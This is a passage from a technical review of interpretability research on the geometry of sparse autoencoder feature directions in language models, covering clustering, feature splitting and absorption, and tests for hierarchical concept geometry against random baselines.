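Liu and colleagues read directions from a network's weights instead of using SAEs. Their toy model resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, but its features are not equally common. In the main experiments, the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α made the frequencies less equal. The models had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. To make the models represent all the features, they added a training term that pushed every feature's vector towards length 1.

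The vectors then split into two groups, with lengths just above and just below 1. The longer ones mostly belonged to common features. They numbered roughly d²/2, close to the most directions an equiangular frame can have, but were capped at the total of 1,000. Their mean squared overlap was near the Welch bound, but this alone is weak evidence because 450 random directions in 30 dimensions would be only 7% above it. The variance of their absolute overlaps is better evidence. In most models it was well below that of random vectors, as expected if the overlaps were becoming equal in size.

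The exceptions were mostly models with very unequal frequencies, where the common features seemed to have more room than they would in an equiangular frame, and the rare features overlapped much more. In some models, the rare features' mean squared overlap was close to 1 and hardly fell as dimensions were added, so they had been squeezed together to make room for the common ones.

Borobia and colleagues also found that some of their small networks spread feature directions more evenly than random. They trained these networks to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily than squared error does. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, R was 1.0006, compared with 1.0187 for random directions. Training can therefore produce well-spread directions under some conditions. However, both results come from artificial tasks, and the features in the model of Liu and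 colleagues occur independently, unlike features in language.

If real models also separate common features best, an SAE that finds mostly common features would miss the rare ones that overlap most. Its dictionary would then look more spread out than the model's full set of features.

### Why 1/d scaling is not evidence of packing

Liu and colleagues then measured the output matrices of four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The mean squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/d as the models became wider. The data were noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

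This agrees with their toy model, but random vectors also follow the 1/d rule, and the lowest possible value very nearly does. For 50,000 tokens, that minimum is only 1.5% below the random value in 768 dimensions and 8% below it in 4,096. A noisy trend across models can't distinguish values this close. Uneven vectors would also follow the trend, but with higher values, if their effective number of dimensions grew in proportion to d.

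At least one of these models is far from both baselines. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output tokens, and Luisto measured an average cosine of 0.27 between the token vectors of the smallest version. The mean squared overlap must be at least the square of that average, about 0.073, which is more than fifty times the random value of 1/768.

A better test would subtract the mean token vector and then calculate the variance of the absolute overlaps as a share of their mean square. A share well below 36% would suggest packing, and a share well above it would suggest clusters. Because this share hardly depends on d, it would also allow a direct comparison between narrow and wide models.

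## Test whether related features cluster

A heavy tail or a steep spectrum shows that some directions crowd together, but not whether the crowded directions represent related things. To test that, we need to group features without looking at their directions, then compare those groups with random ones.

### Compare real groups with shuffled ones

We can group dictionary entries by meaning, such as all entries labelled as place names, or by co-occurrence, such as entries that tend to activate in the same documents. The test statistic is the average overlap between pairs of directions in the same group. We then shuffle the group labels many times, keeping the group sizes, and recalculate the average each time. Shuffling keeps the same set of directions, so a shared component or a steep spectrum affects the real and shuffled groups alike. This makes the shuffled groups a better control here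 than new random vectors.

The test can detect effects far too small to see in a histogram. A group of 20 entries has 190 pairs. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the average overlap over those pairs has a standard deviation of 0.0026, so an average of 0.02 would be more than seven standard deviations from zero. Yet an overlap of 0.02 between any two particular entries would be unremarkable, so it makes sense to report the effect size as well as its significance.

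In some of the toy models that Liu and colleagues trained, rare features overlapped much more than common ones, so a group of rare entries might look clustered even if their meanings are unrelated. Shuffling labels only among entries with similar activation frequencies avoids this.

Another problem with grouping entries by co-occurrence is that strong overlap between their directions can cause the co-occurrence. An SAE usually calculates an entry's strength from an inner product with the activation, so the same token can activate two entries whose directions overlap strongly. Counting entries that activate in the same document but on different tokens removes much of this effect.

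Many researchers instead look at a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, which places each point close to its nearest neighbours, even when the points are random. Among 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, for example, UMAP would place a typical direction beside its closest neighbour although the two overlap by only about 0.15. The map is useful for suggesting groups, but testing those same groups for high overlap would be circular because the map was made from the overlaps.

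### Early signs of neighbourhoods

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model and noticed that similar dictionary entries had similar directions. They also saw feature splitting, in which several more specific entries replace a general one as the dictionary grows. With 512 entries, one responded to base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, three did, and with 16,384, many more did.

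The toy models had led Bricken and colleagues to expect isotropic superposition, their term for features pushing one another apart until they are roughly evenly spaced. They came to think this picture lacked something crucial, because related features clumped together. We could call this clumped arrangement anisotropic superposition.

In 2024, researchers saw the same patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. The entries closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge represented other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz. Entries for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries were further still. An entry for San Francisco in a dictionary of one million entries split into two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million. However, the researchers selected these few neighbourhoods and did not compare them with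 shuffled groups.

Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argued from such maps that the positions of feature directions must carry information beyond a list of the features and their descriptions. If the list captured everything important about an activation space, a map of the directions should look like a random mess, but the maps look interesting. A more cautious reply to Mendel's post reported that, of about 2,000 clusters from the language model Mistral-7B, only the days of the week and the months of the year looked clearly interesting. However, that search was for striking shapes within clusters, and related features can form a cluster without a striking shape.

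### Parallelograms hidden by word length

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for structure at three scales in Gemma-2-2B. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". If one direction turns a country into its capital, the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. They clustered the differences between pairs of vectors, expecting one cluster for each relation.

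This search found mostly noise among SAE directions. Li and colleagues then examined the model's earliest activations, using pairs of words with known relations. Most of the expected parallelograms were badly distorted there too. The largest component of the differences between paired words' activations mainly tracked word length, which is irrelevant to relations such as that between a country and its capital.

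Differences in word length, for example, can hide a parallelogram. Suppose that going from any country to its capital adds 1 along one direction, and that each letter in a name adds 0.3 along a perpendicular direction. Vienna has one letter fewer than Austria, but Bern has seven fewer than Switzerland, so the two differences are (1, −0.3) and (1, −2.1), with a cosine of only 0.67. Removing the word-length direction makes them identical.

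Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate labelled groups while keeping each group compact. The parallelograms became much clearer. However, this method uses labels marking which pairs share a relation, so some improvement is guaranteed. With fewer word pairs than dimensions, it can even separate groups whose labels are random. A more convincing test would fit the projection to some pairs and look for parallelograms among others. The improvement was also found in activations, so it does not show that SAE directions form parallelograms.

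### Entries that occur together lie in the same regions

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues used an SAE with about 16,000 entries from layer 12. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which entries activated in each block of 256 tokens. They tried several measures of co-occurrence, and the phi coefficient matched the geometry best. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

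$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\bullet}\,n_{0\bullet}\,n_{\bullet1}\,n_{\bullet0}}}$$

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both entries activate, n₀₀ the number in which neither does, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only one does. The terms in the denominator count the blocks in which each entry is active or inactive.

They sorted the entries into groups by co-occurrence alone and called the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

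Li and colleagues compared the lobes with the directions in two tests. First, they grouped the entries again using only the cosines between directions. They measured how well the two groupings agreed using adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance agreement. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict an entry's lobe from its direction and tested it on entries left out of training. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the level for random directions.

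This rules out chance, but with 16,000 entries even a weak pattern can be many standard deviations from chance. Suppose the directions were random in the model's 2,304 dimensions, except that each had a component along one axis of +0.1 in the code lobe or −0.1 in the English lobe. Anyone who knew the axis could assign nearly every entry to the correct lobe. But overlaps within a lobe would rise by only 0.01, half the chance spread of 0.02. So an entry's lobe can be easy to predict while the overlaps between individual entries look almost random. This would fit the weak link between joint activity and overlap for individual pairs in DINOv2.

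### A spectrum that is steepest in the middle layers

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how much the SAE directions vary along each principal component. The variances roughly followed a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i raised to a fixed negative power. They fitted this power to the 100 largest variances and got −0.47 in layer 12, compared with −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24.

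On the fitted curves, the largest variance is about nine times the hundredth-largest in layer 12 and about three times near either end of the model. For the same number of random directions in the same dimension, the ratio would be about 1.1. The learned directions are therefore very unevenly spread, especially in the middle layers, which is also where Borobia and colleagues found the least even leverages in the Qwen dictionaries.

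Directions can be spread unevenly without forming clusters, for example if they form a single stretched cloud. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues estimated how much more concentrated the directions were than a normal distribution with the same covariance. They concluded that the directions were strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers. But they also described this excess concentration as lower in the middle layers, so the result is hard to use as evidence for where clustering is strongest.

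### Entries for single tokens

More recently, in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 3.9 million entries from six models. They averaged the overlaps between entries that each responded to one word and its variants. In the first layer of GPT-2, this average was 0.103, compared with 0.022 for the remaining entries, a ratio of 4.7. The ratios in other models were similar, at 4.5 to 5.0.

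This seems to be better evidence of a shared component than of semantic clusters. The single-token entries stand for unrelated words and have only their type in common. Their average cosine with GPT-2's vectors for their tokens was 0.67, and GPT-2's token vectors have an average cosine of 0.27 with one another. If the rest of each direction were unrelated, the entries would overlap by about 0.67² × 0.27, or 0.12, which is close to the measured 0.103. The same calculation is less accurate for the remaining entries, whose cosine with their top token was 0.39, predicting 0.04 instead of the measured 0.022.

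The ratio also ranged from 2.1 to 5.2, depending on how strictly Cho and colleagues defined a single-token entry. A ratio is a poor summary when the lower average is close to zero. If subtracting the dictionary's mean brought that average down to 0.001, the ratio could become very large without any change in how the entries relate to one another. The difference between the averages, compared with the same difference in shuffled groups, would be more informative.

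### How splitting creates clusters

The neighbourhoods and lobes together make it very likely that related entries in trained models' dictionaries overlap more than they would by chance. It is less clear whether the models' own features do, because an SAE can create close neighbours by splitting one feature into several entries.

A few splits can dominate the test. Suppose the SAE splits one feature into 11 entries that overlap with each other by 0.8. In a group of 50 otherwise unrelated entries, the 55 pairs among those 11 raise the average overlap by 0.036, which would make the whole group look strongly clustered.

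Bricken and colleagues conjectured that splitting reveals real features. They think the model packs many similar features closely together, and a small dictionary has to cover several of them with one entry. Their three base64 entries support this. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text. The digit entry also differed in its next-token predictions, giving much less weight to another digit, because the tokenizer would normally have combined two digits in a row into one token. These entries therefore reflect distinctions that matter for the model's predictions.

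Other splits look less useful. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined SAEs on a task in which GPT-2 has to identify who receives something in a sentence, and found that features with only two values split into many smaller entries with no clear interpretation. Splitting can also result from feature absorption, in which a specific entry takes over some of a general entry's cases, or from the SAE using many straight directions to cover a curve.

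### Entries that combine simpler features

Large dictionaries may also contain entries that combine several simpler features. Suppose a model represents red, blue, circle and square with four perpendicular directions, but the SAE learns one entry for each combination of colour and shape. The red circle entry points along the sum of the red and circle directions, and the red square entry points along the sum of the red and square directions. The two entries overlap by 1/2 because both contain red. The dictionary therefore has meaningful clusters even though the model's own feature directions don't overlap.

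Such entries also form exact parallelograms, because the difference between "red circle" and "red square" equals the difference between "blue circle" and "blue square". The search for parallelograms among SAE directions was mostly unsuccessful, which is weak evidence against widespread combinations of this kind, although distractors could have hidden the parallelograms.

In a toy model with known features, SAEs learned combinations of features. The model had two pairs of features in two dimensions, and each input contained one feature from each pair. The model placed the first pair at opposite ends of one axis and the second pair at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on its activations almost always learned the four diagonal directions, each of which represents one combination.

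The training objective explains this. These SAEs were trained to reconstruct the activation while keeping the total strength of their active entries low. If the two features in an input have strengths a and b, entries along the axes need a total strength of a + b, while entries along the diagonals need √2 times the larger of a and b. When the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the diagonal total is lower on average, at 0.94 compared with 1.00. When the strengths are always equal, it is 29% lower.

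In another version of the experiment, 75% of inputs contained only one feature. By the same calculation, the true features now have a lower average sparsity penalty than the combinations, 0.63 compared with 0.77. SAEs found the true features more often, but some still learned combinations, so training can get stuck even when the objective favours the true features. It is also debatable whether learning the diagonals is a mistake when two properties always occur together, because little in the activations then marks the separate properties as more basic.

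### Dictionaries that disagree

If a dictionary described the model's features exactly, retraining the SAE from a different random start should give the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M with dictionaries of 32,768 entries. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that determined their starting weights.

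Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one so as to maximise their total similarity. They did this once with the dictionary directions and once with the vectors the SAE uses to detect each entry, and counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 on both. Only 42% of entries were shared. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the others. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries each, shared 30%.

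The shared entries are not chance matches, because a cosine of 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from zero for random directions in 768 dimensions. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. Many entries found in only one dictionary still had clear interpretations, so a clear interpretation is weak evidence that another run would find the same entry.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, to study what differs between runs. They counted how often each entry of one dictionary reappeared in the others with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training data, about 8% were still unstable.

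The share of unstable entries also depended partly on the type of SAE. In a design that penalises total activation strength, only 0.3% of entries were unstable. This design had about as many entries active at once as the main design, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89%.

The unstable entries mattered less to the model's predictions and more often concerned spelling or punctuation. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable entries. This suggests that clusters based on broad meaning depend mainly on stable entries, which is some reason to trust those clusters.

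Individual unstable directions rarely reappeared, but the region they occupied did. The main components of the unstable directions in one dictionary captured the unstable directions in another almost as well as their own. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs almost always recovered the other 80 features, but the dictionary entries for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs agreed much better on the plane than on the directions within it.

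In such cases, the shared region is a property of the model, but the overlaps within it can depend on the SAE's random initialization. Any 20 directions in a plane overlap heavily, with an average absolute overlap of 0.64 if they are random, so a cluster will appear whichever directions the SAE learns.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions filled less of the space, with an effective rank of 59–65% of the 768 dimensions compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. Some of this difference arises because there were only about 1,600 unstable directions, compared with 8,600 stable ones. Random sets of those sizes would fill 68% and 92% of the dimensions, as measured by the effective number of dimensions k. This comparison is rough because effective rank has several definitions. The agreement between runs is better evidence of a shared region than the lower rank is.

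### Controls for each explanation

| Possible reason for high overlap within a group | Control | Result if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Shuffle labels among entries of similar frequency | Shuffled groups overlap just as much |
| A component shared by all entries or by one type | Subtract the mean of the dictionary, then of each type | The excess disappears |
| Splitting | Merge entries that overlap by more than 0.7, or use a smaller dictionary | The excess mostly disappears |
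| Combined features | Estimate directions from inputs that vary one property at a time | The separate directions overlap much less |
| An arbitrary choice of directions within a shared region | Retrain the SAE with different seeds | The region recurs but the directions don't |
| Patterns in the text that any network preserves | Train the same SAE on a randomly initialised copy of the model | The copy's dictionary has a similar excess |

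Bricken and colleagues believed that the model packs related features closely. If they are right, merging similar entries can remove real structure. Before merging two entries, we can check whether they affect the model's output differently, as the base64 entries did. If they have the same effects and activate in the same contexts, we lose little by treating them as one.

We can also test clustering directly with two dictionaries trained from different seeds. We group the entries in each dictionary by meaning, remove pairs that match across the dictionaries, and measure the overlap between groups with the same meaning. If this overlap is greater than for shuffled groups, the accidents of a single run can't explain the excess. Combined features still could, because every run has the same objective and may learn the same combinations.

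When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable entries fell sharply. Stable entries therefore reflect something GPT-2 learned in training, so a cluster that remains when we keep only those entries is more likely to belong to the model. To build a dictionary for this test, we can pool entries from several runs, keep the ones that reappear most often, and briefly train the resulting dictionary. In their experiments, dictionaries built this way explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

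## Test for hierarchy against chance

Related concepts cluster together, but concepts can also contain other concepts. Birds and mammals are both animals, so a model might give them a shared animal component and separate them along other directions. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derived a precise version of this arrangement and reported it in two language models. However, random words sorted into nested categories produce much of the same geometry, so a test for hierarchy needs controls with the same nesting.

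### The predicted arrangement

A language model's last step gives token y a probability proportional to exp(h·u_y), where h is the last activation and u_y is the token's output vector. Adding a vector v to h changes the log-odds between tokens y and z by v·(u_y − u_z) for any text. Park and colleagues require the vector for "animal" to make animal words more likely without changing the log-odds between any two of them, so every animal word must have the same inner product with the animal direction. They choose the origin so that all other words have an inner product of 0 with this direction, and set the vector's length to the inner product that the animal words share.

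If P is the vector for a parent concept and C the vector for a child, it follows that

$$P\cdot(C-P)=0$$

The bird vector is then the animal vector plus a perpendicular part that sets birds apart from other animals.

The second prediction is that the vectors for the members of a category form a simplex. For mammal, bird and fish, this is a triangle. If the three vectors lay on one line, the model could not raise the probability of one without changing the relative probabilities of the other two. The polytopes in toy models look similar but arise from the pressure to reduce interference.

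Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on how we measure angles. We can stretch the output vectors and shrink the activations to match without changing any prediction, so the predictions don't determine the angles. Park and colleagues use a "causal inner product", which makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes. They estimate it by whitening the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. When they only centred the vectors, P and C − P were no longer perpendicular.

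The test used concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category included the words of all its subcategories, and 593 noun and 364 verb categories had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a model with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. Each concept vector's direction came from a form of linear discriminant analysis, and its length was the average projection of the category's word vectors onto that direction.

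The cosine between P and C − P was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, and the results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

### Nested averages pass without any meaning

Suppose a parent category contains n words and a child category contains m of them. Give every word an independent random vector y with mean zero and expected squared length s. Let P be the average over the parent's words and C the average over the child's. Different words have an expected inner product of zero, so only a word's product with itself contributes:

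$$\mathbb{E}[P\cdot C]=\frac{1}{nm}\cdot m\,s=\frac{s}{n},\qquad \mathbb{E}[P\cdot P]=\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\,s=\frac{s}{n}$$

Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}[P\cdot(C-P)]=0$$

So random words pass the test on average. If the vectors are normally distributed, P and C − P are also independent, and the cosine between them varies as little as that between two random directions, with a standard deviation of 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions. The child also seems to contain the parent, because their cosine is about √(m/n), or 0.71 when the child has half the parent's words.

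A similar effect applies to real words. If the children divide the parent's words without overlap, the average of C − P, weighted by the size of each child, is zero for any vectors. So one child's component along P can be larger than P's own only if another child's is smaller. Park and colleagues used discriminant analysis instead of plain averages, but they note that the two are similar and give nearly the same derivation in an appendix.

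Simplices are even easier to obtain by chance. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane, and unrelated directions give nearly regular shapes, as with the spurious triangles described earlier. The sides of a triangle formed by three random unit vectors in 2,048 dimensions differ by only about 1%.

A plot can also make random categories look well separated if it shows the same words used to compute the category vectors. For example, the average of 100 random word vectors in 2,048 dimensions includes a hundredth of each word's vector, so those words project onto it about 4.5 standard deviations from the rest of the vocabulary.

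### The critical replication and the reply

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on categories that should not have this geometry. They used one set of emotion words, including joy and sadness, and another of five categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects. They also replaced Gemma's output vectors with untrained ones. The plots still showed the same right angles and simplices.

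They explain the right angles with a made-up hierarchy of six letters, in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". If the letters have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the blegg average is (a + b + c)/3. Its inner product with a is 1/3, and so is its squared length, so P·(C − P) = 0. (Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but the example works with averages.)

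In reply to an earlier version of the critique, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines. Park also pointed out that the emotion plot had not used a vector for joy. When Park estimated one, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the chance spread. This overlap is expected if both vectors contain an emotion component.

Park and colleagues then added two controls. The first replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. This is little evidence about meaning, because if the random parent's vector R is unrelated to the child's vector C, then R·(C − R) is about −|R|², and the cosine is about −0.71 when R and C have equal length. The control only shows that the child's vector doesn't contain the unrelated parent's vector, while nested categories guarantee that it contains its own parent's.

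The second control is much better. Park and colleagues shuffled the output vectors among the words, which removes meaning but keeps the nesting. As the derivation predicts, the shuffled categories passed the test. They then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. For random words, the expected value becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[P\cdot(C-P)]=\frac{s}{n}-\frac{s}{0.7\,n}\approx-0.43\,\frac{s}{n}$$

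which corresponds to a cosine of about −0.24 if the child has half the parent's words. The shuffled vectors did move away from 0, to around −0.2, while the real ones stayed close to it.

| Measurement | Random words in nested categories | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of P with C − P, all words | 0 | near 0 |
| The same, from separate 70% samples | about −0.24 | near 0 |
| The same, with an unrelated parent | about −0.71 | far from 0 |
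| Average projection of held-out words (fitted words = 1) | 0 | near 1 |
| Cosine between siblings, such as bird and mammal | 0 | higher for close relatives |

*The values for random words assume a child with half its parent's words and an unrelated parent of equal length.*

The critique is right that the original plots and the simplices are not evidence of learned structure. But it doesn't show that the hierarchy is absent, and the last two rows suggest that it is present. A comment under *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the earlier version of the critique, also suggests this. The commenter drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, but they were smaller than the ones for animals. That would make sense if animal words share a component beyond what averaging alone produces.

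### Tests that random categories fail

Testing on held-out words is a good start, but they must not be variants of the words they were split from. Park and colleagues added plurals and capitalised forms to each category, so a random split can put "dog" in one part and "Dogs" in the other. Such forms tend to have very similar vectors, as Shravan found in DeepSeek-V3.

We can estimate the size of this effect by giving each word a random vector shared by four identical variants. Held-out variants would then have an average projection of about 0.7 instead of 0, and the cosine from separate 70% samples would be −0.09 instead of −0.24. Real variants are not identical, so the true effect should be smaller. But the shuffle both separated the variants and removed meaning, and we can't tell which change moved the cosine. A better test would keep all variants of a word together, both when shuffling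 and when holding out data.

With such a split, we can estimate two animal vectors, P₁ and P₂, and a bird vector, C, from three groups with no words in common. If birds have the full animal component, P₁·C should equal P₁·P₂, and both should be clearly above zero. Both are also close to equal for random categories, because both are close to zero, so equality alone doesn't show hierarchy.

Shared words are less likely to explain the similarity between siblings, because most sibling categories have few words in common. The shuffled control keeps any shared words, and its cosines were near 0. The sibling similarity is probably the best evidence in the original work, but it shows only that related categories have similar directions, not that the differences between them are perpendicular to the parent.

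Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, avoided nested averages by using one vector per word. They predicted that the principal components of a WordNet tree would separate its largest branches first, such as plants from animals, and then smaller ones, such as birds from fish. They tested this on many 15-word trees, and in Gemma 2B the leading components matched the prediction much better than when the words were shuffled.

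This is good evidence that the output vectors reflect the hierarchy, but they could do so without any special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart also ran the parent–child test on vectors they built only from how often words should occur together, given their distance in WordNet. Those vectors came close to passing.

Interventions can provide stronger evidence, but not all do. Park and colleagues added the direction from plants to animals to the last activation. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average (standard deviation 1.17), while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by −0.06 (standard deviation 1.22). At this layer, however, the change is an inner product between the added direction and the output vectors, so the intervention repeats the geometric measurement.

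The change in log-odds was also measured on the same words that had determined the direction. On those words, two nested categories of about 160 random words each would give a change of 5.1 for the parents and 0 for the children, both with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Two other pairs of parents are more convincing, because the log-odds changed by 9.8 between fluids and solids and by 14.4 between scientists and contestants, while random categories of at least 50 words could produce a change of about 9 at most, assuming vectors of average length.

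Intervening in an earlier layer would be a more independent test, because the rest of the model has to process the change. Adding an animal direction there should make held-out animal words more likely without changing the balance between birds and mammals, while adding a bird direction should change that balance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) begins to study hierarchies in the middle layers, including concepts that take more than one token, such as Babe Ruth. Whitening the output vectors is justified only for the last layer, so it isn't clear which angles to measure in earlier layers.

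### How feature absorption distorts a hierarchy

Testing SAE entries for hierarchy is harder, because SAEs tend to merge parent features with their children. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a toy model in which a child feature was active only when its parent was. The SAE learned an entry for the parent that was inactive whenever the child was active. The child's entry had absorbed the parent's direction and represented both features. The researchers call this feature absorption.

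The cause is the same sparsity penalty that leads SAEs to learn combined features. If the parent and child have perpendicular directions p and q, both with strength 1, a single entry along (p + q)/√2 can reconstruct the activation p + q with a strength of 1.41, while separate entries for p and q need a total strength of 2.

Absorption also changes the geometry. The model's own directions, p and q, are perpendicular, but the absorbing entry overlaps with the parent's entry by 0.71. At full strength, the difference between the two entries is (p + q) − p = q, which is perpendicular to p. The SAE has therefore produced exactly the predicted parent–child geometry from two unrelated directions.

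Absorption leaves gaps that are hard to predict. In *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe an entry for words starting with S that might activate on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured a case where the main entry for "s" activated on 77% of the relevant tokens, and a more specific entry for "st" activated in its place on some of the others.

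The paper counted 7,067 absorbing entries in 31 SAEs and found that none lay inside its parent entry. If "inside" refers to the tokens that activate the entries, this is almost true by definition, because an absorbing entry activates where its parent does not. A search for children that activate only alongside their parents will therefore miss absorbed pairs.

Such a search also finds false pairs. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry with no clear meaning that was active on 20% of tokens and appeared to be the parent of most of the more specific entries. Another entry responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and one of its supposed children responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was active on these political words too, but only weakly.

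Cao and colleagues add a second condition to exclude such cases. They train a linear probe to detect when the child entry is active, and require the directions of both parent and child to align with the probe's weights. The political entry scored much lower than the true children. But an absorbing entry would score well on this condition because it contains the parent's direction. Alignment alone therefore does not show that the model represents the hierarchy in this way.

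### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training nested dictionaries. The smallest contains only the first few entries, each larger one includes all the entries of the one before it, and each is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own. In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent's entry but not the child's. Its squared error on p + q is 1 if the parent's entry is active and 2 if it is inactive, so training favors keeping it active.

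Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With about 40 entries active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka autoencoder and 0.49 for BatchTopK. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training doesn't fully solve the problem. Matryoshka training is already widely used. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters use a Matryoshka loss.

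The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues assigns each child entry to a parent and lets it activate only when the parent does. If a child stops activating during training, the method can move it to another parent. On GPT-2, with about 24,000 entries, the Tree SAE did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and found more pairs that met both conditions. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they seemed to cover different cases. However, the rigid tree left many dead entries, and some pairs still failed the alignment condition.

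Another design, the matching-pursuit SAE, encourages children to be perpendicular to their parents. In the same comparison, it reconstructed the activations best but did worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption and splitting. Perpendicular parents and children therefore don't guarantee a good hierarchy.

These designs make some hierarchical geometry likely regardless of the training data. In a Tree SAE, a child feature can activate only when its parent does, so this pattern is not evidence about the model. Training the same design on activations from a randomly initialised model, or on activations with no hierarchy, would show how much of the remaining hierarchical structure comes from the design.

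Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tested ordinary TopK dictionaries with several of the controls a hierarchy test needs. They use "absorption" for nearly the opposite case, in which one parent entry replaces its children. Suppose each of k active children adds the parent direction plus a separate part of length α, and each active entry costs λ. Using one entry per child costs λk and leaves no error. Using only the parent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

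$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

They then tested whether this threshold predicted how strongly dictionaries for Pythia-160M favoured parent directions over child directions. They chose their measurements using 50 WordNet families and applied them unchanged to new ones. After controlling for family size, the correlation was −0.61 for 75 families in layer 6 and −0.91 for 41 families in layer 11. Replacing the children with words from other families did not reproduce either result in 500 attempts.

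The result depends on the measurement, however. In layer 11, a second measurement, based on the family's average direction, gave a value within the range for random families. Zhang and colleagues had also abandoned the measure they originally registered because it depended too much on family size. Testing on new families makes that change less worrying, but the random families did not match the real ones in word frequency or similarity of spelling.

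They also added the layer 6 parent directions to the model's activations. Adding them made words for the parent category more likely, subtracting them made those words less likely, and random directions had smaller effects. But the child directions had the same median effect as the parent directions. These results show that the model uses this part of the space, but they don't distinguish "animal" from "bird". That would also require measuring whether each direction changes the balance between birds and other animals.

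## Look for circles and curves that single directions break up

Some concepts fit an order better than a hierarchy. The days of the week form a cycle, and temperatures form a continuous range. A model could give each day or temperature range its own unrelated direction, or it could place the days around a circle and the temperatures along a curve. A dictionary of single directions can look much the same in both cases.

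### The argument from weekday order

In a June 2024 post on SAE feature geometry from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Mendel imagines a copy of an activation space that has the same features but places their directions at random. Mendel expects the copy to be less useful to the model, because the weekday directions lie on a circle in calendar order and random placement would lose that order. Superposition explains why directions must overlap, but it doesn't explain the order.

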